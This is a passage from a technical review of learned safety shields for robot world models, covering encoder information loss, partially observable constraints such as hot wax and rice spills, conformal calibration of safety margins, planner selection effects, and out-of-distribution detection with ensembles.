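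One fix is to add a loss that makes the model reconstruct the agent's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. In a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction in the state space that the actions can influence during the sequence. This works well for keeping information about a robot's own balance, but the encoder may still leave out an obstacle that the robot can't move.

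*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a failure that involves no model error. A cart balances a pole and must stay on a 4-metre track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed, whose dynamics don't depend on the cart's position. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle but the cart started at different positions. The latent states and control inputs were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions could distinguish these runs, however long its memory.

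A guarantee is still possible if safety varies only by a limited amount among the states that share a latent state. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety margin, which is negative in a violation, and suppose the shield keeps a latent estimate of this margin from falling below zero in the model. For a system that starts within the estimated safe region, Mootz and colleagues prove that

$$h(x_t) \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right).$$

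Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, $L$ is how steeply the safety estimate can change, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the shield lets the estimate approach zero. Each group of states that share a latent state has a reference state at which the estimate must not overstate safety. $\bar D$ is the largest drop in true safety from a reference state to another reachable state in its group. The designer has to add the whole bracket to the shield's safety margin. A more accurate latent model reduces the first term but not the second.

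They then trained 30 pairs of encoders on the cart-pole. One encoder in each pair had an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The extra loss lowered the median estimate of $\bar D$ from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge. With it, 29 of 30 encoders left some of the track usable after subtracting the margin, while none of the ordinary encoders did. The benefit did not appear in the measured model error, which averaged 1.29 with the extra loss and 0.96 without it. The conditions were easy because the encoders received the true physical state instead of images.

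### A robot that can't see heat

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested the same problem on a real robot arm. Latent shields depend on the latent state to capture the variables needed to decide whether a constraint holds. In a traditional controller, an engineer lists temperature as a variable, and the controller can track its uncertainty about it. A learned latent state may not represent temperature at all, so the model can't represent uncertainty about it either.

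In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one Dreamer world model on ordinary camera images and another on ordinary and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. They computed the safety labels for both models from the infrared images. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the shield had to lift it.

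With both cameras, the shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20. It did intervene, on average well before the wax overheated, but its learned backup policy then left the pan where it was. In held-out recordings, the world model with only the ordinary camera wrongly predicted a violation in 15% of rollouts, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. One of its wrong predictions was that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Training a backup policy in such a model does little to favor lifting the pan.

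In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle started in a hot zone, and ordinary images showed burn damage only after it had left. The backup policy trained on these images stopped the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated but the damage never became visible. When trained on infrared images instead, the policy learned to accelerate out of the zone.

The second task was to tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. The wax task had an estimation gap, meaning that the camera doesn't reliably show whether a violation is happening now. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger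 made this mistake once.

### Detecting the loss and working around it

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about safety before seeing the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is the fraction of uncertainty that the observation removes, so it is 0 if the observation contains no information about safety and 1 if it determines safety completely. Training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output gives an estimate that is a lower bound on this ratio, so a low estimate can also mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information.

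For the wax, the ratio was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with infrared. The classifier's accuracy was 87% with the ordinary camera and 97% with infrared, which makes the ordinary camera look much better than it is. For the rice, the camera alone scored 0.96, because it shows spills clearly once they happen. Finding a prediction gap requires comparing rollouts with what happened. Even then, the overall scores of the two rice models were almost identical. The difference appeared only in cases where their predictions disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about three quarters of those.

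Both checks need a trustworthy source of labels. The wax labels came from the infrared camera, so a team that had never measured temperature couldn't have discovered the gap this way.

The remedy for the wax task uses infrared images only in training. The world model receives ordinary images but has to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The resulting shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The information ratio didn't improve (it was 0.15), because training can't add information to an image, but the model got better at predicting what lifting the pan would do. The shield still couldn't judge well when to intervene. On the infrared brightness scale, where 0.75 counts as overheating, it stepped in at an average of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), while the shield with both cameras stepped in at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07). *PIGDreamer* (2025) applies a similar idea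 to simulated agents by training a second world model on the true state and discarding it at deployment.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues changed the shield's threshold without changing the world model. They used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold at which the shield should accept about 12% of the actions that cause a spill. The camera-only shield then had to reject any action with a predicted risk of 2% or more, while the shield with touch could allow up to 24%. Both let 14% of the full bottles spill. With empty bottles, the shield with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only shield allowed only 18%. Calibration had replaced most of the camera-only shield's missed violations with false alarms, which is unavoidable when full and empty bottles look the same.

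### How much caution does a latent state force?

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure these forced false alarms from recorded data. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is the share of safe transitions that have a hazardous one in their cell:

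$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

If a shield makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, it must reject every transition in any cell that contains a hazard, even the safe ones. It can accept all other cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions such a shield can reject. If all 100 pans fall into one cell, the overlap is 1.

They used this to compare three places where safety labels can enter a system. The labels can train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, contribute to the world model's own training loss, or train a separate safety encoder. In the test, a planner steered a ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block that only the camera could detect. When the shield rejected an action, the ball braked. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking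 that followed. They set each shield's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Measure | Frozen world model | Labels in the training loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions rejected | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that were accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

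Without a shield, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended in contact. The separate encoder prevented most of those contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other two, perhaps partly because those two stopped the ball so often.

The frozen model's internal state kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Both scenes of every pair fell into the same cell, so the shield never distinguished them. The model was trained with the action-reconstruction loss that Toso and colleagues proposed, so that loss didn't preserve an obstacle the ball couldn't move.

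Adding labels to the world model's loss helped very little in the maze study, whereas the extra loss on the cart-pole encoders had a large effect. The cart-pole loss used the cart's exact position as its target and had ten times the weight, which may explain the difference. The maze study also had only one trained model for each of the first two designs, so it is weak evidence against putting labels in the loss, which He and colleagues did in latent shielding.

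The overlap is better for ranking latent states than for predicting false alarms. The classifier on the frozen model rejected 30% of safe actions, far fewer than 96%, because it could distinguish transitions within a cell and was allowed to miss some hazards. Using more or fewer cells changed the figures, but the separate encoder stayed well ahead.

The world model can't simulate a separate encoder's latent states, which is a drawback for predictive shields. The shield in the maze judged each action directly, without a rollout, and its labels already included whether the ball could brake in time. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) met the same problem when they adapted existing image encoders to safety tasks. Fine-tuning the encoders substantially improved collision avoidance, but the dynamics model no longer fitted them.

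Solving the pan problem takes another sensor, or an action that reveals the temperature. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because hot and cold pans would still look alike in them. When the encoder has dropped something visible, a different training objective or a second encoder can recover it.

### Errors in the violation predictor

Even when the latent state contains the hazard, the violation predictor may not detect it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example in which one action is safe, another is unsafe but earns more reward, and the training data contain no example of the unsafe event. The predictor assigns both actions a cost of zero. Penalising violations more heavily during training doesn't help, because the penalty is multiplied by that predicted cost. A shield that uses this predictor accepts both actions.

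More data fixes this error only if it includes the violations that were missing. Calibration also needs labelled hazards. Under the formula Mootz and colleagues use, a threshold that accepts at most 2% of hazards needs at least 49 labelled hazards, and one that accepts at most 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

Written knowledge about a constraint can partly replace examples of violations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of the constraint and have it write a cost function stricter than the constraint itself. They check the function against recorded safe states and any available violations, then roll out a learned dynamics model to generate imagined violations for training. This reduced real violations in a range of simulated robot tasks, even when the recordings contained no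 violations. But the method requires the meaning of each state variable, which nobody can supply for the numbers in a learned latent state.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. Random mistakes tend to average out as the dataset grows, but systematic ones don't. For example, a crash detector labels the braking car safe at speed 4 with 5 cells of road left, although the crash is already unavoidable. A shield with a long enough rollout can still predict the crash, but a predictor that classifies single states learns the wrong boundary, and more labels from the same detector make it more confident in that error.

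*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) measures this effect at racing speed. In 2.6% of the states that looked safe from the obstacles' positions alone, a collision was already unavoidable. The labelling procedure found these states by trying a library of escape manoeuvres. With only one manoeuvre in the library, it marked collisions as unavoidable in 6.5%, so a poor choice of manoeuvres would have trained the predictor to raise false alarms.

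Automatic labels can go wrong in other ways. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* examines a method that applies other actions to an expert's states and labels the resulting states unsafe. In this 2025 comparison, many of those states were right next to the expert's safe ones. The maze study trained its encoders and classifiers on labels that missed contacts during the pushes themselves, although the final tests used corrected labels.

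Some labels are correct but vague. *TraCeS* (2025) learns from labels that show only whether an episode contained a violation, not when it happened. It estimates how much each step reduces the probability that the episode is still free of violations, and uses these estimates as costs. More episodes can help here by showing which behaviour the violating ones share.

A predictor cannot learn a constraint that nobody specified, no matter how much data it has. If the labels mark only spills, the predictor is not trained to treat a burnt pan as a violation, even when the world model predicts the burning perfectly. Wang and colleagues classify this as an error in the evaluation criterion, which a better world model would not fix. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user add a constraint at run time by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The shield then treats sufficiently similar latent states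 as failures. This avoids retraining for each new constraint, but the shield cannot distinguish an overheated pan from a cold one if the encoder gives both the same latent state.

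## Can errors measured on held-out data restore a guarantee?

The guarantee for approximate model-based shielding requires a small one-step error in every state, which nobody can check for a neural network. Conformal calibration instead uses errors that a designer can measure. The designer runs the model on recordings it never trained on, measures how far off each prediction is, and adds a safety margin large enough to cover most of those errors. Under one assumption about the data, the margin covers the next error with a chosen probability, regardless of how the model works internally.

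### From errors to a margin

The usual version of the method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, and compute it for each of the $n$ cases in the other part.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
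4. Use that score as the margin around every new prediction.

Suppose a world model predicts how far a car travels while braking, and the designer has 19 held-out braking manoeuvres. Only underestimates are dangerous, so the score is the real distance minus the predicted one. Seventeen of the scores are below half a metre, and the other two are 0.8 and 1.3 metres. For 95% coverage, the margin is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil 0.95 \times 20 \rceil = 19$. With 19 scores, that is the largest, 1.3 metres. The shield accepts an action only if the road left afterwards is at least the predicted braking distance plus 1.3 metres.

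If the next manoeuvre's error and the 19 old ones are all equally likely to be the largest of the 20, the new error is the largest with probability 1/20. In all other cases the margin covers it. With only 18 errors, the formula requires the nineteenth smallest, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin has a 95% guarantee. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 errors.

The "equally likely" step assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if any of them trade places. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a terrible model gets a very wide margin.

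The car with overestimated brakes shows how exchangeability fails. If all 19 calibration manoeuvres start at speed 4, the margin is 4 cells, but the car needs a margin of 9 whenever it brakes from speed 6. Adaptive methods, like the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), adjust the margin during use as new errors come in.

### What 95% coverage means

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the guarantee is an average, taken over new cases and over calibration sets.

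The second average matters mostly when the calibration set is small. With 19 errors, the designer has a 13.5% chance of drawing a set whose margin covers fewer than 90% of future cases. With 1,000 errors, a nominal 95% margin nearly always covers between about 93.6% and 96.4% of them.

A harder problem is that coverage is averaged over cases. Suppose 96 of every 100 braking manoeuvres take place on dry asphalt and 4 on ice, and the model is slightly wrong on asphalt and badly wrong on ice. A margin can then reach 95% coverage by covering almost every manoeuvre on asphalt and none on ice, so the car overshoots whenever the road is icy. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not fix this.

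*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage in each individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A designer can still calibrate separately for groups known in advance, such as icy roads, if there are enough data for each group. Kim and colleagues did something similar with the bottle of rice by calibrating only on spills, so their average was over hazardous pours rather than all pours.

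### A calibrated tube around a predicted path

*JEPA-Shield* describes a shield for parking manoeuvres that predicts motion in latent space but checks the constraints in physical coordinates. Its world model encodes three overhead camera images and simulates a proposed action sequence. Small networks, trained on recorded vehicle positions, convert the latent rollout into future positions and headings relative to the vehicle's current position. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The predictions reach 4.8 or 6.4 seconds ahead in 0.2-second blocks.

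Calibration used 1,000 recorded trajectories. Each contributes a single score, its worst error anywhere along the path:

$$R = \max_{h,\,d} \; \frac{|x_{h,d} - \hat x_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

Here $x_{h,d}$ is the real value of coordinate $d$ after block $h$, $\hat x_{h,d}$ is the predicted value, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest training-data error for that coordinate and block. Dividing by $\sigma_{h,d}$ keeps the blocks furthest ahead, which have the largest errors, from determining every score. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the calibrated value $\hat q$ is the 951st smallest score. The states within $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$ of the prediction form a tube around the predicted path.

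Because the designers scored whole trajectories, a new trajectory has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the tube from the first block to the last. If they had calibrated each of 32 blocks separately at 95%, the 5% chances of a miss would add up to more than 100%, which would guarantee nothing about the whole path. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates on whole trajectories, because successive steps of one run depend on each other and so aren't exchangeable with independent calibration samples.

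The shield requires every state in the tube to satisfy every constraint. This matters for a tractor with a trailer even when the predicted path is nearly straight, because a small uncertainty about the angle between the two means the back of the trailer could be in a wide range of positions.

The next step resembles Bastani's test for recoverable states, with stopping as the backup policy. The shield starts from a stopping plan that has already passed. It checks whether the vehicle can take the first proposed block and then stop, then the first two blocks and then stop, and so on until a check fails. It keeps the last version that passed. If the first block fails, the vehicle follows the stopping plan.

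The planner tries random variations of an action sequence and averages them, giving more weight to the ones that look better. The shield corrects each variation and then the average. The average needs correcting too because the average of two safe paths, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, can lead into the obstacle.

### The parking experiments

The test had 96 parking tasks in each of three simulated settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real parking lot. A run counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, with a trailer, jackknifed. It counted as a success if the vehicle ended within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target without any violation.

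| Planner | Success, car | Success, tractor-trailer | Success, photorealistic car | Unsafe runs, tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with calibrated tube | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% | some |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| Learned safety score as a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 41.7% |

The full shield had no violations in any of the 288 runs. Most of the improvement in tractor-trailer success came from the shield without the tube. Adding the tube produced 9 more successes in 96 runs, which could be due to chance, but removing it brought back violations in both of the simpler settings.

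The last row shows the alternative that many planners use, in which a network predicts the clearance to the nearest obstacle and the planner subtracts a large penalty when the prediction is negative. This did worse than the planner with no shield, which suggests that predicting motion in physical coordinates already helped a lot.

Zero violations in 288 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. At that rate, if the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations would be $0.99^{288}$, or about 5.5%. For the tractor-trailer alone, with 96 runs, the result is compatible with a rate of about 3%, which is still a large improvement on 34.4%.

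The simulator also makes stopping easy for the backup policy. Its vehicles respond to speed commands instantly, so they stop in almost no distance, and the shield never detects danger too late to stop, as happens with the braking car.

### What the parking theorem leaves out

*JEPA-Shield* carefully limits its theorem to one returned plan that the vehicle executes to the end without replanning. This is much weaker than a guarantee of no violations while parking. In the experiments, the planner made a new plan after every block. One tractor-trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and each plan has its own 5% chance that the vehicle leaves the tube. Leaving the tube is harmless when nothing is nearby, so the real risk is far lower than those numbers suggest, but the theorem doesn't bound it.

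It also covers only the ends of blocks. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle moves 30 centimetres between checked moments.

Calibration measures only errors in predicted motion. The theorem assumes that the shield never overestimates the clearance to obstacles, and the design treats obstacles as stationary. If the network that processes the image misses a bollard, the vehicle can stay inside its tube and still hit the bollard.

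Finally, the plan the shield returns must be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. I worry about this assumption most in any such system, because the plan and the trajectories come from different sources.

 The calibration trajectories follow actions that an expert or a controller recorded. The planner picks its own.

### Why a planner's choice strains exchangeability

For the tractor-trailer, the planner generates 640 variations in each of six rounds, so it considers 3,840 candidates for every plan. Suppose the tube covers the real path for all but 5% of them, or about 190 candidates. If the planner were equally likely to choose any candidate, the chosen plan would still have a 95% chance of being covered. But a model that underestimates how wide the trailer swings makes tight turns look short and clear, and a planner that favors short, clear paths will tend to choose those turns.

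Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage on random cases puts no limit on how often the chosen case fails. In their example, a decision consists of two numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and it is allowed only if $u + v \le 1$. The learned constraint ignores $u$ and allows any $v \le 1$. Its error on random decisions is $u$, so a margin that covers 90% of them is about 0.9, which tightens the constraint to $v \le 0.1$. An optimiser that maximises both $u$ and $v$ then always returns $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, which is a violation because the sum is 1.1. Raising the coverage to 99% changes the answer to $u = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, which is still a violation.

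The same effect appeared in three engineering problems: a chemical reactor, a processing plant and a water network. Margins that covered 89 to 94% of random inputs hardly changed how often the optimiser's decision broke the true constraint. For the reactor, the violation rate was 48.8% without the margin and 48.5% with it. In a second experiment on the reactor and the plant, coverage at the chosen decisions fell below 90% in 26 of 30 runs, and to 17% in the worst case.

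The optimiser's selection of points causes much of the margin's loss of coverage. Optimisers tend to end up near the learned constraint's boundary, where the constraint may be less accurate, so Thind and colleagues compared the chosen points with random points equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered the random points better, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

These were one-off design decisions, not robot plans, and the parking planner averages many candidates instead of taking the single best one. The 17% figure therefore can't be applied to a shield, but the theorem still can, because it shows that good coverage on recorded actions is no evidence of good coverage on chosen ones.

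### Calibrating on the plans that the planner returns

One possible way to correct for the planner's preferences is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble its choices. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) develops this approach for models that propose new proteins and then predict how well those proteins work. But Thind and colleagues prove that it can't be used when the optimiser's decisions lie exactly on the boundary of the learned constraint. Randomly drawn calibration data land there with probability zero, so there are no cases to weight.

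Their own, more direct repair is to fix the margin first, let the optimiser solve 300 new problems with it, and check each answer against the true constraint. For a target violation rate of 12%, they certify the margin if at most 19 of the 300 answers violate the constraint. They then tested 30 margins on fresh problems. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. The certificate applies to one optimiser and one mix of problems, so a team that changes its planner has to repeat the certification.

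The order of the steps matters because changing a shield's margin changes which plans it allows. The new plans have different errors, so the old calibration no longer applies to them.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, avoid this loop by keeping the margin out of the planner. An existing driving planner selects a path from its candidates as usual. The method then compares the clearance predicted for that path with the clearance that the recorded traffic would have left. Because these calibration errors already include the effect of selection, the guarantee applies to the path the planner picks. It requires whole driving sessions to be exchangeable, but not the moments within a session.

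On 300 recorded sessions with a 90% target, measured coverage was between 93.3% and 96.7%. With a single predicted future for the surrounding traffic, the method had to subtract 1.43 metres from every predicted clearance and could certify a non-negative clearance for 68.7% of paths. When it averaged over the worst of many predicted futures, the correction fell to 3 centimetres and the share of certified paths rose to 87.3%.

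Calibrating a robot's shield this way means executing the planner's own plans and seeing which ones fail. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware, a trustworthy estimate requires letting the robot fail in the ways the shield is meant to prevent.

### Calibrating each step of a latent plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the safety check in latent space. It calibrates a bound on the error of a one-step latent prediction, the threshold of a classifier that recognises violations, and the boundary of the region where the model has data. The planner computes feedback that steers the robot back towards the planned path, and a tube of latent states that the robot could reach if the error at every step stayed within the calibrated bound. The whole tube has to pass the classifier and stay in the region with data.

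Their theorem states that the real latent states stay in the tube for all $T$ steps of a plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The calibration divides $\delta$ equally among the steps, so a 10-step plan with $\delta = 0.1$ needs 99% coverage at each step. The theorem assumes that each step's error is exchangeable with the calibration errors and that the feedback controller works for all errors of the calibrated size. It does not cover the classifier's mistakes, which are an additional source of error.

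In the tests, an arm had to keep one joint out of a range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without lifting it above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs without a violation. The planner with tubes had 35 runs per task.

| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With calibrated tubes | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
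| Learned latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

The cube task is the most informative because the planner tends to lift the cube higher than necessary and therefore often reaches the height limit. Adding the tubes changed the planner from usually breaking the limit to rarely breaking it. But even no violations in 35 runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. The trials on real arms used the planner without its safety constraints.

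The theorem accounts for little of the measured safety. For the rope, the calibration allowed an error rate of 0.4. Even if that rate covers the whole 10-step plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out, but also report that the data came from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the models were trained on those transitions, their errors there are smaller than on new ones, and the margin is too narrow.

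*Pixels to Proofs* argues that the transitions in the expert data resemble those the planner meets, and it keeps the planner within the region the data covers. Both help, but neither makes the planner's steps exchangeable with the expert's. The paper uses unweighted calibration. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which shares two authors with it, calls weighted calibration essential for planning with learned dynamics, because execution differs from training and the steps of a run are correlated.

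### Keeping the guarantee out of the learned model

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, concede that deployment "routinely violates" exchangeability and design their system so that no guarantee depends on it. A world model predicts how likely each of 16 candidate actions is to cause a collision, get the robot stuck or make progress, and ranks the actions. A separate shield with no learned parts then removes every action that fails any of eight checks, including checks on joint limits, the space the robot sweeps through, and whether it could still stop in time.

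Calibration can also mean that predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the actions with a predicted collision risk of 70% should end in a collision. An extra training loss cut the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.14 to 0.04. Zhong and colleagues also set a conformal threshold on the collision risk, but the shield determines the final action.

Every action the shield lets through provably satisfies the eight checks, however wrong the world model is. This follows directly from the shield's design. The robot's physical safety also depends on the checks being right, which requires an accurate description of the robot and reliable sensing of its surroundings.

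They ran 600 simulated episodes of household manipulation tasks with each configuration:

| Configuration | Episodes with a collision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor ranking | 18% | 54% |
| Shield only | 4% | 55% |
| Ranking only | 9% | 59% |
| Both | 3% | 62% |

The shield accounts for most of the drop in collisions. Adding the ranking to it raised success by 7 points and lowered collisions from 4% to 3%, but the change in collisions is too small to tell from chance. The remaining 3% shows that actions can pass every check and still end in a collision.

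The figures for the risk score alone are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues report that it missed 14% of collisions, with a threshold chosen to catch 90% of them on validation data. Random scores should miss about 10% with a threshold chosen the same way, but they report that random scores missed 88%.

This design loses much of the appeal of learned shields, because someone has to specify each hazard and how to measure it. For example, none of the eight checks would detect a pan that is about to overheat.

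## What happens when the world differs from the training data?

A margin set by conformal calibration covers new errors only if they are of the same kind as the errors used for calibration, and distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose a learned shield for the braking car was trained on recordings of careful driving on dry summer roads. The car can encounter situations outside the training data in three ways, and in each case the shield may confidently predict safety.

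Snow produces images unlike any in the training data. The encoder still maps each one to a latent state, and the state for a snowy road may be close to the one for a clear road. The rest of the shield then runs as usual on the wrong state.

Ice changes how a car brakes, but an icy road may look the same as a dry one, so the model predicts the stopping distance it learned on dry asphalt. The prediction doesn't look doubtful because the training recordings contain many similar-looking cases.

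If the training data came from careful drivers, a new task policy may drive the car faster than any of them did, so the model has to extrapolate even though the road and the brakes haven't changed. The shield can cause the same kind of shift, because each intervention takes the agent along a path that the task policy wouldn't have chosen. Both shifts can happen without anything optimising against the model, but such optimisation makes the problem worse.

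When a world model extrapolates beyond its training data, the shield can raise false alarms or miss violations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on a simulated car that never turned right. Their shield raised false alarms wherever only a right turn could prevent a collision. Missed violations are the bigger concern when the training data contains few accidents. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that world models that generate video often downplay or omit the danger signs and severe consequences of hazardous actions.

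### A safety value learned in the world model

The shields in this section build on Nakamura's latent safety filter, which replaces long rollouts at run time with a safety value computed in advance. A violation predictor gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative in a violation. The safety value $V$ is the lowest margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

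$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means a violation is unavoidable. This is the exact shield's backward computation, except that reinforcement learning approximates it using rollouts in the world model. The same training produces a backup policy that chooses the highest-value actions. At run time, the shield predicts one step ahead and switches to the backup policy if the predicted state's value is at or below a small threshold.

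A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. With a task policy that tended to grab the bag by the wrong end, the arm spilled some in 11 of 15 lifts without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a recorded lift that had caused a spill, changing the bag or the background. The training data showed only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. The shield still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, although it began to intervene before the Classic bag spilled.

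Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder gives all these bags similar latent states, while the transition model has learned how only one kind of bag moves. If so, the same similarity that lets the shield handle new colours also leads the model to predict that an M&M's bag will move like a Skittles bag. A handful of replays can't confirm this explanation, but they show that a shield can work despite a new appearance and still fail when the dynamics change.

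### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

One way to detect missing data is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start with different random weights. The networks make nearly the same prediction where there is plenty of data, but their predictions may differ where there is none.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this idea in a shield called UNISafe. In the paper's simulated car task, when a rollout takes the car into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data, the predicted images suddenly show the car somewhere safe. Without this idea, a shield could rely on that rollout and treat driving into the region as safe.

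UNISafe trains five or ten small networks beside the finished world model. Each takes a latent state and an action and predicts a bell curve $f_k$ over the next latent state. The shield needs to distinguish a lack of data from an outcome that is random anyway, so it measures disagreement as

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is a kind of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the combined distribution is much wider than its parts and $u$ is large. Its maximum is $\log K$, or about 2.3 for ten networks.

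Seo and colleagues use conformal calibration on held-out runs to set a threshold $\epsilon$ for how much disagreement is too much. For the simulated car, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new run from the same source exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar situations the threshold will catch, because the calibration data contain none.

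The shield then treats any transition above the threshold as a violation. It replaces the margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and computes the safety value as before. The agent therefore keeps away from states that lead unavoidably into unfamiliar territory, and the backup policy learns to prefer actions that the model has data about. If even the backup policy's action causes too much disagreement, an optional rule stops the robot and asks for human help.

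### What UNISafe prevents

In the first simulated test, the car had to stay within a strip of the map, and none of the 1,000 training runs left it. UNISafe had no examples of violations, yet it correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. These results depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 caused the shield to misclassify 57% of the unsafe states as safe.

Giving the networks the action as well as the state also mattered. A detector that measured only the unusualness of the predicted latent state classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. The world model tends to produce familiar-looking predictions even when the action is unfamiliar.

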